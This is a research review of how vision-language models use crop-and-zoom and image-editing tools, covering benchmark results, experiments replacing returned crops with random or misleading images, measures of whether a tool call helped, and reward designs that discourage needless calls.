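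Scale found that 71% to 82% of the mistakes made by the three models it examined closely came from misreading the image, even though all three could crop and enhance the pictures. Similarly, *VTC-Bench* (2026), which requires models to chain several visual tools, found that open models often gained little from the tools, while proprietary ones did much better. Tools helped GPT-4o restore degraded images, but several models got worse at tasks that required precise measurements.

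Public results for the newest models mostly give one score per model, which doesn't show how much tools contribute. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of visual reasoning over images and video, the *Leaderboards* page from Scale Labs, the company behind the benchmark, lists 55.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 46.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Failures fixed and successes broken

A net gain of 5 points on 100 questions could mean that tools corrected 5 wrong answers and did no harm, or that they corrected 30 and made 25 correct answers wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues built a method to distinguish such cases in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026).

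Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right without tools. The researchers then offer it a zoom tool and sort the answers that change:

| Change when tools are on offer | The model made a call | The model made no call |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer becomes right | 9 | 1 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | 4 | 1 |

The net gain is 9 + 1 − 4 − 1 = 5, so the model scores 65 with tools. Answers can change without a tool call because the tool description in the prompt can itself alter what the model writes. Ma and colleagues measured this effect by describing the zoom tool but blocking its use. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

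Each of the four numbers is the product of three factors. For the 9 answers that a call fixed,

9% = P(wrong without tools) × P(call | wrong) × P(right | call, wrong)

If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong without tools, it might call the tool on 30 of those and get 9 of the 30 right, so tool calls would fix 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.09 of all questions. If the model improved and its tool-free failures fell from 40 to 20 while the other two rates stayed the same, tool calls would fix only 4.5 questions per 100, even though the model used the tool as well as before.

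#### What training changed

Ma and colleagues applied this method while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with a crop-and-zoom tool. They tested each model at 21 points during training, with and without the tool, on V\*Bench, both parts of HR-Bench and the three levels of VisualProbe. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

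| Model | Without tools, before → after training | With tools, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 → 63.4 | 41.9 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 → 69.3 | 61.2 → 74.2 |

Most of the improvement appears even without tools. Qwen2.5-VL gained about 23 points with tools and 15 without them. Access to the tool initially lowered its score by 6 points but eventually raised it by 2. Qwen3-VL gained 13 points with tools and 16 without them, so the tool's benefit shrank from 8 points to 5.

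At each checkpoint, Ma and colleagues measure how far tool-free accuracy has moved from its starting value, and how far the gap between accuracy with and without tools has moved. They then add up the sizes of these movements over the whole run and calculate the gap's share of the total, which was 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The calculation ignores direction, so the 22% for Qwen3-VL mostly reflects a shrinking tool advantage, not the tool's contribution to the gain.

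To check whether tool practice had caused the tool-free improvement, the researchers repeated the training without the tool. Final tool-free accuracy differed by less than 1 point for both models, so practice with the zoom tool contributed almost nothing to the improvement. The researchers also kept the vision encoder fixed, so the tool-free gains must have come from better use of the same kind of image tokens.

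Training changed the tools' effects mainly by reducing harm. When Qwen2.5-VL zoomed on a question that it could answer without tools, it got the question wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. When the models zoomed on questions that they failed without tools, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 41.1% to 36.6%.

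The models improved considerably on the questions they had failed at the start, but little on those they still failed without tools after training. The second comparison is a little unfair, because training removes the easier failures and leaves a harder set.

#### Why the remaining failures remain

Ma and colleagues read through some of the stubborn cases themselves. They took 370 questions from V\*Bench, HR-Bench 4K and the hardest part of VisualProbe that Qwen2.5-VL failed without tools both before and after training, and that it still failed with tools at the end. In 99 of these, the model had made a call:

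- In 52, it cropped the wrong part of the picture.
- In 37, the crop contained the evidence, but the model still answered wrongly.
- In 10, it found the right region, but the target was still too small or ambiguous after zooming.

The model made no call in the other 271 cases. The researchers labelled a random 100 of these and judged that the model should have zoomed in for 82 of them. If that share holds for all 271, missed calls account for about 222 of the 370 failures, far more than the 52 bad crops. A call would not have fixed all of these failures, given how often the model's actual calls went wrong.

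When a tool call fixed an answer, the crop usually seemed to be the reason. Two human judges and Gemini 3 Pro agreed that the crop had helped in 93.0% of these cases for Qwen3-VL and 63.4% for Qwen2.5-VL.

A small training bonus for correct answers that included a tool call made Qwen2.5-VL zoom more often, but it did not solve the problem of missed calls. The extra zooming corrected more wrong answers and also made more right answers wrong. Ma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches a model to avoid mistakes caused by a tool more than to use the tool well. They tested one tool and two open models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not carry over to the strongest models or to code as a tool, which produced far larger gains for o3 on TIR-Bench.

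### Questions that are not about small details

Zooming is less obviously useful when the answer depends on how several parts of a scene fit together.

Kim and colleagues found that their model became more accurate as it stopped zooming. They measured this on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions about height, location, orientation and relations among several objects in photographs. Tool use also declined when they trained on a different set of 6,000 questions, so the small size of their original training set doesn't explain the decline.

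The paper calls the early zooming scaffolding because a version that could not zoom during this training ended up slightly less accurate. But that version also started from Mini-o3, which had already learned from thousands of zooming examples, so it missed only some further practice. The reward for varied attempts that gave the best result was an entropy term, which favours spreading probability over more possible next words and actions.

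*Rethinking Multi-Image Re-Representation in Multi-Image Understanding* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answering, CoT prompting and the use of image operations on questions that involve several pictures. The ten operations included cropping, rotating, placing pictures side by side, overlaying them and subtracting one from another to show which pixels differ. The paper tested Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026.

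On a task about spotting fine differences between pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 7.3% when it answered directly, 46.1% with CoT prompting and 59.9% with tools. CoT prompting accounted for most of the gain over direct answering. For each of the other two models tested, tools scored 6.0 points higher than CoT prompting. On a task about comparing the state of things across pictures, all three models did worse with tools than with CoT prompting.

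For GPT-5.4, these effects cancel out in an average. MosaicBench is the researchers' own set of 560 questions that require precise visual evidence, while M4Bench and BLINK are existing benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 without tools | GPT-5.4 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| MosaicBench, precise comparisons | 72.0 | 86.0 |
| MosaicBench, orientation | 55.8 | 51.7 |
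| MosaicBench, all | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| M4Bench, fine differences | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| M4Bench, comparing states | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| M4Bench, all | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| BLINK | 73.9 | 68.3 |

A tool that subtracts one image from another works very well for precise comparison. It helps little with questions about the general meaning of a scene, where the extra images may only distract the model.

Another experiment tested making useful pictures separately from using them. On a BLINK task about which of two points is closer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.2% with CoT prompting, 74.2% when it had to operate the tools itself, and 82.3% when the researchers gave it altered pictures prepared by another model. The altered pictures could help, but Qwen3-VL-8B was not good at producing them.

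The research team then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to use the operations, and its MosaicBench score rose from 45.2% to 63.3%, just above GPT-5.4's score with the same tools. The training questions came from the same generator as the test questions but did not overlap with them. On the general benchmarks BLINK and MMIU, the model scored 2 to 4 points lower than before training.

### What each call costs

In the chart example, the context grew from 1,500 tokens to 4,150 over three rounds. The model generated text four times, starting from contexts of 1,500, 2,550, 2,950 and 4,050 tokens. If the system reprocesses the whole context each time, the model reads 11,050 tokens in total, about seven times as many as in a single pass. Systems that store and reuse their earlier computation avoid much of this reprocessing.

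Large images use up the context quickly. Mini-o3 uses one token for each 28 × 28 pixel square, so its 32,000-token context fits only two images of 12 million pixels, compared with about a dozen of 2 million pixels. Training it with a limit of six turns instead of 16 shortened a run from ten days to about three, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The number of tool calls per question means little unless it is compared with the gain in accuracy. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B made 90 calls per 100 questions on V\*Bench and gained 9.4 right answers, or about 10 calls for each extra right answer. It needed about 13 calls for each extra right answer on VisualProbe and 25 on HR-Bench 8K. On MMStar, it made 75 calls per 100 questions and got two fewer right answers.

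Models that make more tool calls aren't always more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that Mini-o3 averaged 3.05 calls per question across their seven benchmarks and scored 56.9%, while Thyme, another open tool-using model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 0.11 calls and scored 60.6%. Mini-o3 did better on VisualProbe, the test it had trained for, scoring 34.8% to Thyme's 28.4%. On VisualToolBench, GPT-5 passed more tasks than o3 with fewer calls (10,212 versus 16,116). People who solved those tasks typically needed fewer than five calls.

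The pattern also holds for a recent OpenAI model. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) gave five models the same set of visual tools, and GPT-6 Luna made the fewest calls per question while scoring higher than both Qwen models. Fewer than 1% of any model's calls returned an error, so failed calls do not explain the weaker models' lower scores. Luna may have got more information from the original image and so needed the tools less.

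The delay from tool rounds is harder to estimate, because few studies time their models. BEE, which imagines its crops, was faster than DeepEyes on 8K images by enough to suggest that the rounds took up most of DeepEyes' time, although the two systems differ in other ways.

#### Counting the needless calls

A right answer after a zoom doesn't prove that the zoom was necessary. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, tested individual calls by pausing a model just before each one and measuring the probability it gave to the correct answer in three situations:

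- U_now, if it had to answer at once
- U_real, after receiving the crop it asked for
- U_random, after receiving a random crop of the same size, averaged over three crops

Two differences then describe the call:

D = U_real − U_now

E = U_real − U_random

D measures whether the tool call helped, and E measures whether this particular crop's contents helped. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 before the call, 0.90 after the real crop and 0.60 after random ones. Then D is 0.40 and E is 0.30, so the call was needed and the model used what the crop showed. If the probability before the call had been 0.89, D would be only 0.01 and the call would count as needless, which the researchers call "spurious".

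After imitation training on zooming examples, only 10% to 12% of a model's calls passed both tests. For agents released by other groups, the average share of spurious calls across V\*Bench and the two parts of HR-Bench ranged from 47% to 84%, depending on the agent. These figures depend on each model's own probabilities, and they count a call as spurious if it confirms an already confident answer, even though its only harm is using up budget.

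### Learning when to call

Ordinary training doesn't discourage needless calls, because a right answer earns the same reward with one zoom as with five. Peng and colleagues changed the reward to depend on the calls as well. A right answer still earns 1, but each call that fails either test subtracts 0.05, and each call that passes both adds a bonus that grows with the smaller of D and E. With at most six calls, the penalties total at most 0.30. A right answer therefore always earns at least 0.70 and a wrong one never more than 0, so the model can't increase its reward by making fewer calls if that leads to a wrong answer.

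Training the same starting model with this reward led to scores of 89.5% on V\*Bench, 80.2% on HR-Bench 4K and 76.4% on HR-Bench 8K, which are 6.3 to 9.4 points higher than with a reward for right answers alone. The spurious share fell to between 31% and 36%. The number of calls per question hardly changed (1.78 compared with 1.84), so the model mainly learned to make better calls rather than fewer. The method needs five extra probability measurements for every call it checks during training.

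Zhao and colleagues trained directly for fewer tool calls. Their training compares only the attempts that reached the right answer and favours those with lower penalties. It penalises calls whose crops barely affected the reasoning that followed, judged by how much less likely that text becomes when random crops replace the real one. It adds a further penalty for every call on questions that the untrained model could reliably answer without tools.

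The method cut tool calls by 12.39%, from 1.13 to 0.99 per question, compared with the same training without these penalties. Average accuracy stayed at about 68%, but on the questions where tools had originally done harm, it rose from 47.6% to 61.5%.

The trained model still did not learn to tell which questions benefited from a tool. It averaged 0.97 calls on questions that needed no tool and 1.00 on those that benefited from one. It had mostly stopped making second and third calls. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that cutting repeated calls doesn't show that a model can decide whether to call a tool at all.

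A cruder version, which penalized every successful crop, came closer. It averaged 0.27 calls on questions that needed no tool, with no loss of accuracy on them, and 0.74 on questions that benefited from one. Its accuracy on the second group was 70.7%, compared with 77.2% for the full method. Its average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was only 1.6 points lower, so anyone who pays for each call might reasonably prefer it.

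A model also has to choose the right tool. *ToolVision* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on when and how to use specialist tools. Its average object-counting error on one test fell from 44.7 to 11.6, and its accuracy on HR-Bench 4K rose by 9.0 points. These gains are relative to the original model, so they combine the effects of the tools and the training. The drop in counting error is still notable because written reasoning often fails at counting and zooming alone helps little.

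## Do models use the images their tools return?

When a model answers more questions correctly with a zoom tool, the crops may contribute little to the improvement. The tool description changes the prompt and each call adds text to the context, and either could change the answer even if the returned image had no effect. To isolate the image's effect, researchers have to change only what the tool returns.

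Wang and colleagues did this with six open models: DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3, Thyme, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. They distinguish three routes to an answer. The model can answer from the original image, or it can request a crop and answer from what the crop shows, as intended. The request itself can also affect the answer regardless of what the crop shows, for example by making the model more confident in its first guess.

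### Removing the tool, then replacing the crops

The simplest comparison was between each model's scores with and without its tool on five benchmarks of fine detail. DeepEyes scored the same or up to 1.4 points lower with its tool. Mini-o3 scored 4.8 to 21.3 points higher, with the largest gain on VisualProbe, whose questions resemble those it was trained on.

Wang and colleagues then left the tool on but replaced each crop a model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. The table shows accuracy on V\*Bench, in percent. In the last column, a model that reached the limit of 12 calls had to answer immediately.

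| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | never reached the limit |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | never reached the limit |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | never reached the limit |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

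Thyme's steady score is weak evidence because the model made only about one tool call per ten questions, which left few crops to replace. DeepEyes, by contrast, zoomed in about once per question, and its accuracy was the same whether it received the region it had selected or a random one.

Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points. It often detected that a crop didn't show what it had requested and called the tool again, so its calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question. It reached the limit on 84.8% of the questions, and unfinished attempts count as wrong. Forcing an answer recovered 13 of the lost points for Mini-o3 and much more for the Qwen3-VL models.

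The forced scores are still below what the same models achieve with no tool. The irrelevant crops must have confused the models or led them into long searches that ended badly, because a model with no crops has even less evidence and still scores higher. The fall of 64.2 points therefore shows that Mini-o3's answers depend on what its tool returns, but it is much larger than the 5.5 points the real crops had added.

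Scores also depend on how convincing the false crop looks. When the tool returned plain black images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops. In one recorded case, the model attributed the blank image to a technical fault and went back to the original picture.

### Replacing one crop at a time

Sabotaging every call changes the whole course of a model's reasoning. To find out what a single crop contributes, Wang and colleagues paused three of the models around each call and read the probabilities they gave to the answer options. They summarise these as a gap:

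g = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

They measured the gap before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop that replaced it, averaging over three random crops. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the rise that the real crop produces minus the rise that a random one produces:

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.50 before a call and the strongest wrong option 0.30, a gap of 0.20. After the real crop the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, a gap of 0.75. After a random crop they are 0.55 and 0.25, a gap of 0.30. The real crop raises the gap by 0.55 and the random one by 0.10, and VEG is the difference between these increases, 0.45. The 0.10 is the effect of making a call and receiving some image. The measure resembles the second test that Peng and colleagues apply to each call, except that theirs uses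 only the probability of the correct answer.

On V\*Bench, the averages over all calls were:

| Model | Rise in the gap after the real crop | Rise after a random crop | VEG | Calls with almost no VEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the correct answer after zooming, but a random crop produced nearly nine tenths of that rise. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a random crop had no effect on average, so the whole gain came from the content of the real crop. Its low-value calls were mostly ones where the gap was already above 0.95, which left little room for improvement. These made up 64% of its calls, and VEG averaged 0.55 in the rest.

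Mini-o3's crops helped less in later calls. Average VEG fell from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 on calls from the fourth onwards, while the share of calls in which the real crop did noticeably worse than a random one rose from 11% to 21%.

### Which answers gain from the tool

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort every answer into four groups. In the first, the model made no call. In "Calling Without Looking", either the gap was above 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", at least one crop was informative, but the model kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95 or reached the limit. The remaining answers are "Calibrated", meaning the model used its tool well. The table gives each group's share on V\*Bench, and its last two columns give the accuracy gain from having the tool, in points.

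| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Total gain | Gain from the Calibrated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

In every model that gained from its tool, most of the gain came from the Calibrated group, and the other groups added little or took some away. Wang and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool-use, because the average gain is real but makes zooming seem broadly useful when it helps only a minority of answers. The pattern also held on the 4K part of HR-Bench, and moving the two thresholds changed it little.

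Access to the tool raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 36.2 points on the Calibrated answers and left it unchanged on the rest. Mini-o3's gain was less concentrated. Its Calibrated answers gained 7.3 points on average, compared with 5.5 for those in "Calling Without Looking" and 5.9 for those in "Looking Without Planning". The Calibrated group accounts for most of Mini-o3's gain largely because it is the biggest group.

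The label "Calling Without Looking" is also too broad, because it covers answers where a crop misled the model as well as answers where the crop had no effect. VEG counts only movement towards the correct answer, so a crop that pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer gets a negative score. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly, even its most useful crop had an average VEG of −0.43, which means the model used the crops and was misled by them. Only about 17 of its 191 answers were wrong, so reclassifying them would hardly change the share of answers in each group.

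Independent evidence supports the grouping as a whole. In about 58% of the "Calling Without Looking" cases, the model had already written its final answer in its reasoning before its first call, compared with 28% of the Calibrated cases.

### Training a model with the images withheld

All of these interventions took place at test time, in models trained on real crops. Shao and colleagues removed the images from training as well. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 recorded traces of tool use, in which the tools mostly crop or compute with code. One version received the images that the tools returned. The other still wrote out each tool call in full, but a fixed line stating that the image output had been skipped replaced every returned image, in both training and testing.

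The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is the original model answering directly, with no tool training and no tools.

| Benchmark | Trained with images | Trained without them | Original model, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 78.5 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| HR-Bench, 4K | 69.3 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| HR-Bench, 8K | 64.4 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| MMStar | 61.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| CV-Bench, 2D | 73.4 | 72.3 | 75.5 |
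| CV-Bench, 3D | 72.2 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Average | 69.8 | 71.2 | 73.9 |

The version that never received an image scored higher on four of the six benchmarks and 1.39 points higher on average. It also took 2.9 seconds per question instead of 4.1. With one training run of each kind, a 1.39-point difference is too small to show that images lower scores, but the result does show that this model did not need them on these tests.

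Shao and colleagues argue that the benefit people attribute to the returned image comes from the text of the tool call, in which the model has already written what it is looking for and where. They tested this by giving Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 questions from the training traces with different amounts of information. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the original image, 73.1% with only the first stretch of reasoning and the cropping code, and 79.4% with both the image and that text.

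This test has two weaknesses. A model that could see the image wrote the first stretch of reasoning, so that text may describe much of what the image shows and include a first guess at the answer. The researchers checked that the answer rarely appears in the code, but not whether the reasoning reveals it. The comparison also used the original image instead of the returned crop, so the test doesn't measure what the crop adds.

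Two further experiments fit the explanation badly. In a smaller run with 9,500 traces, Shao and colleagues trained versions with parts of the text missing and averaged each version's scores on three benchmarks. The full text gave 73.1%, reasoning without code 66.3%, and code without reasoning 61.8%. Removing both gave 71.6%, almost as much as the full text. The researchers think this last model learned nothing about tools and answered as the original model would. In another experiment, they shuffled the crop coordinates between training examples, so that the code pointed to the wrong places. Accuracy was 78.6%, against 78.3% with the correct coordinates. If the call helped by recording where to look, wrong locations should have lowered accuracy.

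The last column of the table suggests a simpler reading, that training mostly taught a small model to handle the tool format without losing the accuracy it already had, which it could learn with or without the images. The original model without tools had a higher average than both trained versions, so neither kind of training produced a gain over it to explain. When offered a tool before any training, the original model averaged only 60.8%.

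### Pictures that show the wrong thing

An irrelevant random crop or a missing image doesn't contradict the original picture, so a model that ignores it and answers from the original may be behaving sensibly. Tests that use them can therefore miss a dependence on returned images that only a misleading image would reveal.

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on misleading pictures, including the closed models GPT-5.5, o3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open Qwen3-VL-32B. Newer models have since replaced the three closed models at the top of the rankings. The benchmark's 1,200 questions cover subjects from geometry and chemistry to robot scenes. To keep only questions that require the picture, the researchers had a model attempt each one five times from a detailed written description and dropped any it got right at least three times.

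Each model was tested under four conditions. In the first, it reasoned in text only. In the second, it proposed edits to the picture, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line, but nobody carried them out. In the third, an outside image editor made the requested edits and returned the new picture. In the fourth, the editor returned a picture with the relevant content deliberately altered, for example by changing markers in a scene so that an object count came to 5 instead of 2. The models were not told about the alterations. Accuracy is in percent.

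| Model | Text only | Edits proposed but not made | Edits made | Edits made wrongly | 3D scenes only, edits made → made wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 52.5 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 67.5 → 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 77.5 → 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 57.0 → 40.0 |

Correct edits barely helped. Only o3 scored higher with them than with text alone, by 0.3 points. Wrong edits lowered every model's score by 1 to 4 points overall and by 5 to 20 points in 3D scenes, where the questions are about objects' positions and attributes.

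The wrong edits also changed between 33% and 54% of answers, depending on the model. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer a hard question differently on each attempt, so the drop in accuracy is the safer measure. That drop also depends on how well the pictures were altered. In a check of 120 altered pictures, 57% met all five of the researchers' criteria, such as looking natural and misleading the model on the point in question. On those 68 cases, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, or six questions.

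The lack of benefit from correct edits is weak evidence about cropping, because a crop copies part of the picture exactly, whereas the image editor often made mistakes. An automatic judge scored the models' proposals at least 0.95 out of 1 for relevance on average, but scored the editor's execution only about 0.6. GPT-5.5's accuracy in geometry, where a misplaced line can ruin a problem, fell from 81% with text alone to 46% with edits.

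### Why the results differ

Some models depend on the crops their tools return and others do as well without them, because they have learned different things. Mini-o3 learned to search over many rounds and react to each crop, so false crops ruined its answers. DeepEyes learned to make a single zoom and did as well without it. Shao and colleagues' model never received an image from a tool, so it had no reason to rely on one.

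The benchmarks also leave little room for crops to improve accuracy. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B already answered about 74% of the questions in Shao and colleagues' set correctly without tools, and Zhao and colleagues found that a slightly newer model reliably answers most questions in V\*Bench and HR-Bench with or without them. VisualProbe, where Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B gained the most from real crops, was not part of the withheld-image experiment. Wang and colleagues tested only cropping and zooming, which return parts of a picture that the model already has in some form. They make no claim about tools that return other information, such as a measured distance or text read from the image.

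Models may also differ in how well they can process an enlarged view. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that views produced by tools, such as a zoomed panel, made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate but made several open models less accurate.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues tested a closed frontier model. Wang and colleagues note that measuring VEG requires a model's probabilities, which such models don't expose. Their other two interventions require only control over what the tool returns, which outside researchers can have. In *ViRA* (2026), for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna call the researchers' own zoom tool through the companies' APIs, so the researchers could make the tool return false crops.

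Neither study used a set of questions designed so that only the returned image contains the answer, and this gap matters more than the other for the argument about tool rounds. For example, if shrinking an image has made a serial number unreadable, the text of a tool call can give the label's position but not the digits, so a model without the crop would have to guess. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current benchmarks for this reason and suggest that the images may matter for fine visual differences, which are hard to put into words.

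### Rewarding the calls that matter

Wang and colleagues suspect that the training reward causes this, because when only the final answer is rewarded, a correct attempt that needed its crop gets the same reward as a correct attempt that made a pointless tool call. They present this as a hypothesis because testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

Peng and colleagues took one model that had learned by imitation and trained several versions of it on the same questions with different rewards. They count a tool call as needless unless it raised the probability of the correct answer and its crop raised that probability more than a random crop would.

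| Reward | Accuracy on V\*Bench | Calls per question | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (after imitation) | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Correct answer only | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Plus a reward for calls where this crop beat a random one | 82.2% | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Plus a reward for calls that beat answering at once | 84.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Plus a reward for calls that passed both tests | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

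These runs support half of the hypothesis. Most tool calls remained needless when only the answer was rewarded, and rewarding the right calls removed many of the needless ones and raised accuracy. But 88.2% of the calls were already needless before reinforcement learning began, so the model learned to make them by imitating recorded traces, not from the answer-only reward.

The share of needless calls is a slightly circular measure, because the last version was trained on the same two tests that define it. Peng and colleagues therefore also compared each model's accuracy when stopped after its first call with its accuracy when it answered at once. With the answer-only reward, the real crop lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. With the full reward, the real crop raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and accuracy was 11.0 points higher than with a random crop. The full reward outperformed the answer-only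 reward by the most, 15.8 points, on the smallest third of targets, where a crop should matter most.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a reward that counted only correct answers and proper formatting also revealed little about tool use. When they continued training with reinforcement learning, the version that received images had stopped calling tools by step 300. The version that received none was still calling them on 75% of questions at step 800, although those calls could not return anything. The reward was the same for both.

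*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods for judging tool calls by what they reward. Some, such as DeepEyes, add a bonus when a correct answer used a tool. Others scale the bonus by how much a tool helps on that question, and still others reduce the reward for an attempt with tools when attempts without them also succeed. A further group has a judge assess each call or compare it with a teacher's path.

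*ToolVision* is one of the methods that decide whether to reward tool use based on the question. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model attempts each question several times with and without tools. During training, it receives a bonus for using tools only on questions where they helped, and a penalty for very long chains of calls. However, the bonus rewards every call on those questions, including useless ones.

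*TACO* (2026) scores each tool call by comparing the model's answers just before and after the tool runs, so a call that turns a right answer wrong gets a negative score. This is a good test of whether the call helped, but it doesn't show whether the image was the reason. Peng and colleagues applied TACO's test to their starting model and found that 19.4% of the calls the test would reward on V\*Bench had crops that did no better than random ones.

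Zhao and colleagues judge a tool call by how much the reasoning after it depends on the real crop. The score is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. However, it measures whether the model wrote about the crop, and a model can describe a crop accurately after it has already settled on an answer.

### Reading a tool trace as an explanation

A tool trace, the record of a model's calls and the reasoning between them, can't establish on its own that the model used the images its tools returned. For example, a trace might show a crop around a glove, a sentence about the glove's texture, and then the answer "rubber". The model may have based its answer on the crop, but the trace would look much the same if it had decided on "rubber" beforehand and cropped the image out of habit.

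Wang and colleagues recorded an example in which DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of. Before zooming, the model wrote that rubber was a common material for gloves in food preparation. The tool then returned an image of random coloured noise. DeepEyes wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material with a smooth, pliable texture, and answered rubber. This description did not match the returned image, though it may well have been true of the original photograph.

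Inspecting a crop doesn't establish whether it made a difference either, since even a crop that clearly shows the right object may not have. Peng and colleagues tested two automatic judges that assessed each call by looking at the image it returned. Of the calls the better judge approved on V\*Bench, 21.0% passed both tests, compared with 11.8% of the calls the judges chose from.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) suggests a better standard for such explanations. An accurate account of which inputs a model used should predict what the model does when someone removes or supplies one of them. For a tool trace, the claim "the model read the price from this crop" implies that a crop showing a different price will change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the crop was not its source. The test covers only the model's behaviour, not what happens inside it.

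Replacing the returned crop with a random one tests whether the model needed that region. Altering the crop's content to contradict the model's answer tests whether the model would have detected the conflict. The second test is fairer to a model that zooms in to confirm an answer it has already reached. When the crop supports that answer, the call has almost no VEG, and Peng and colleagues would count it as needless, but it is still a check if a contradictory crop would have changed the answer.

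Even when a model uses a crop, it puts what it sees into words before it answers. In Zhang's experiments with open models, answers followed a false written sentence even when the picture contradicted it, so the model's description of the crop seems worth checking separately. A trace can contain the right crop, a wrong description of it and an answer that follows the description, in which case the crop explains neither the answer nor the mistake.

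If a reader has a trace but can't rerun the model, the order of events is the most useful clue. If the final answer appears in the reasoning before the first tool call, the crops probably didn't produce it. The trace is more informative when the text after a crop includes a detail that could not have come from the first, smaller version of the image, such as the digits of a serial number, and the answer depends on that detail. A reader can check those digits against the crop.
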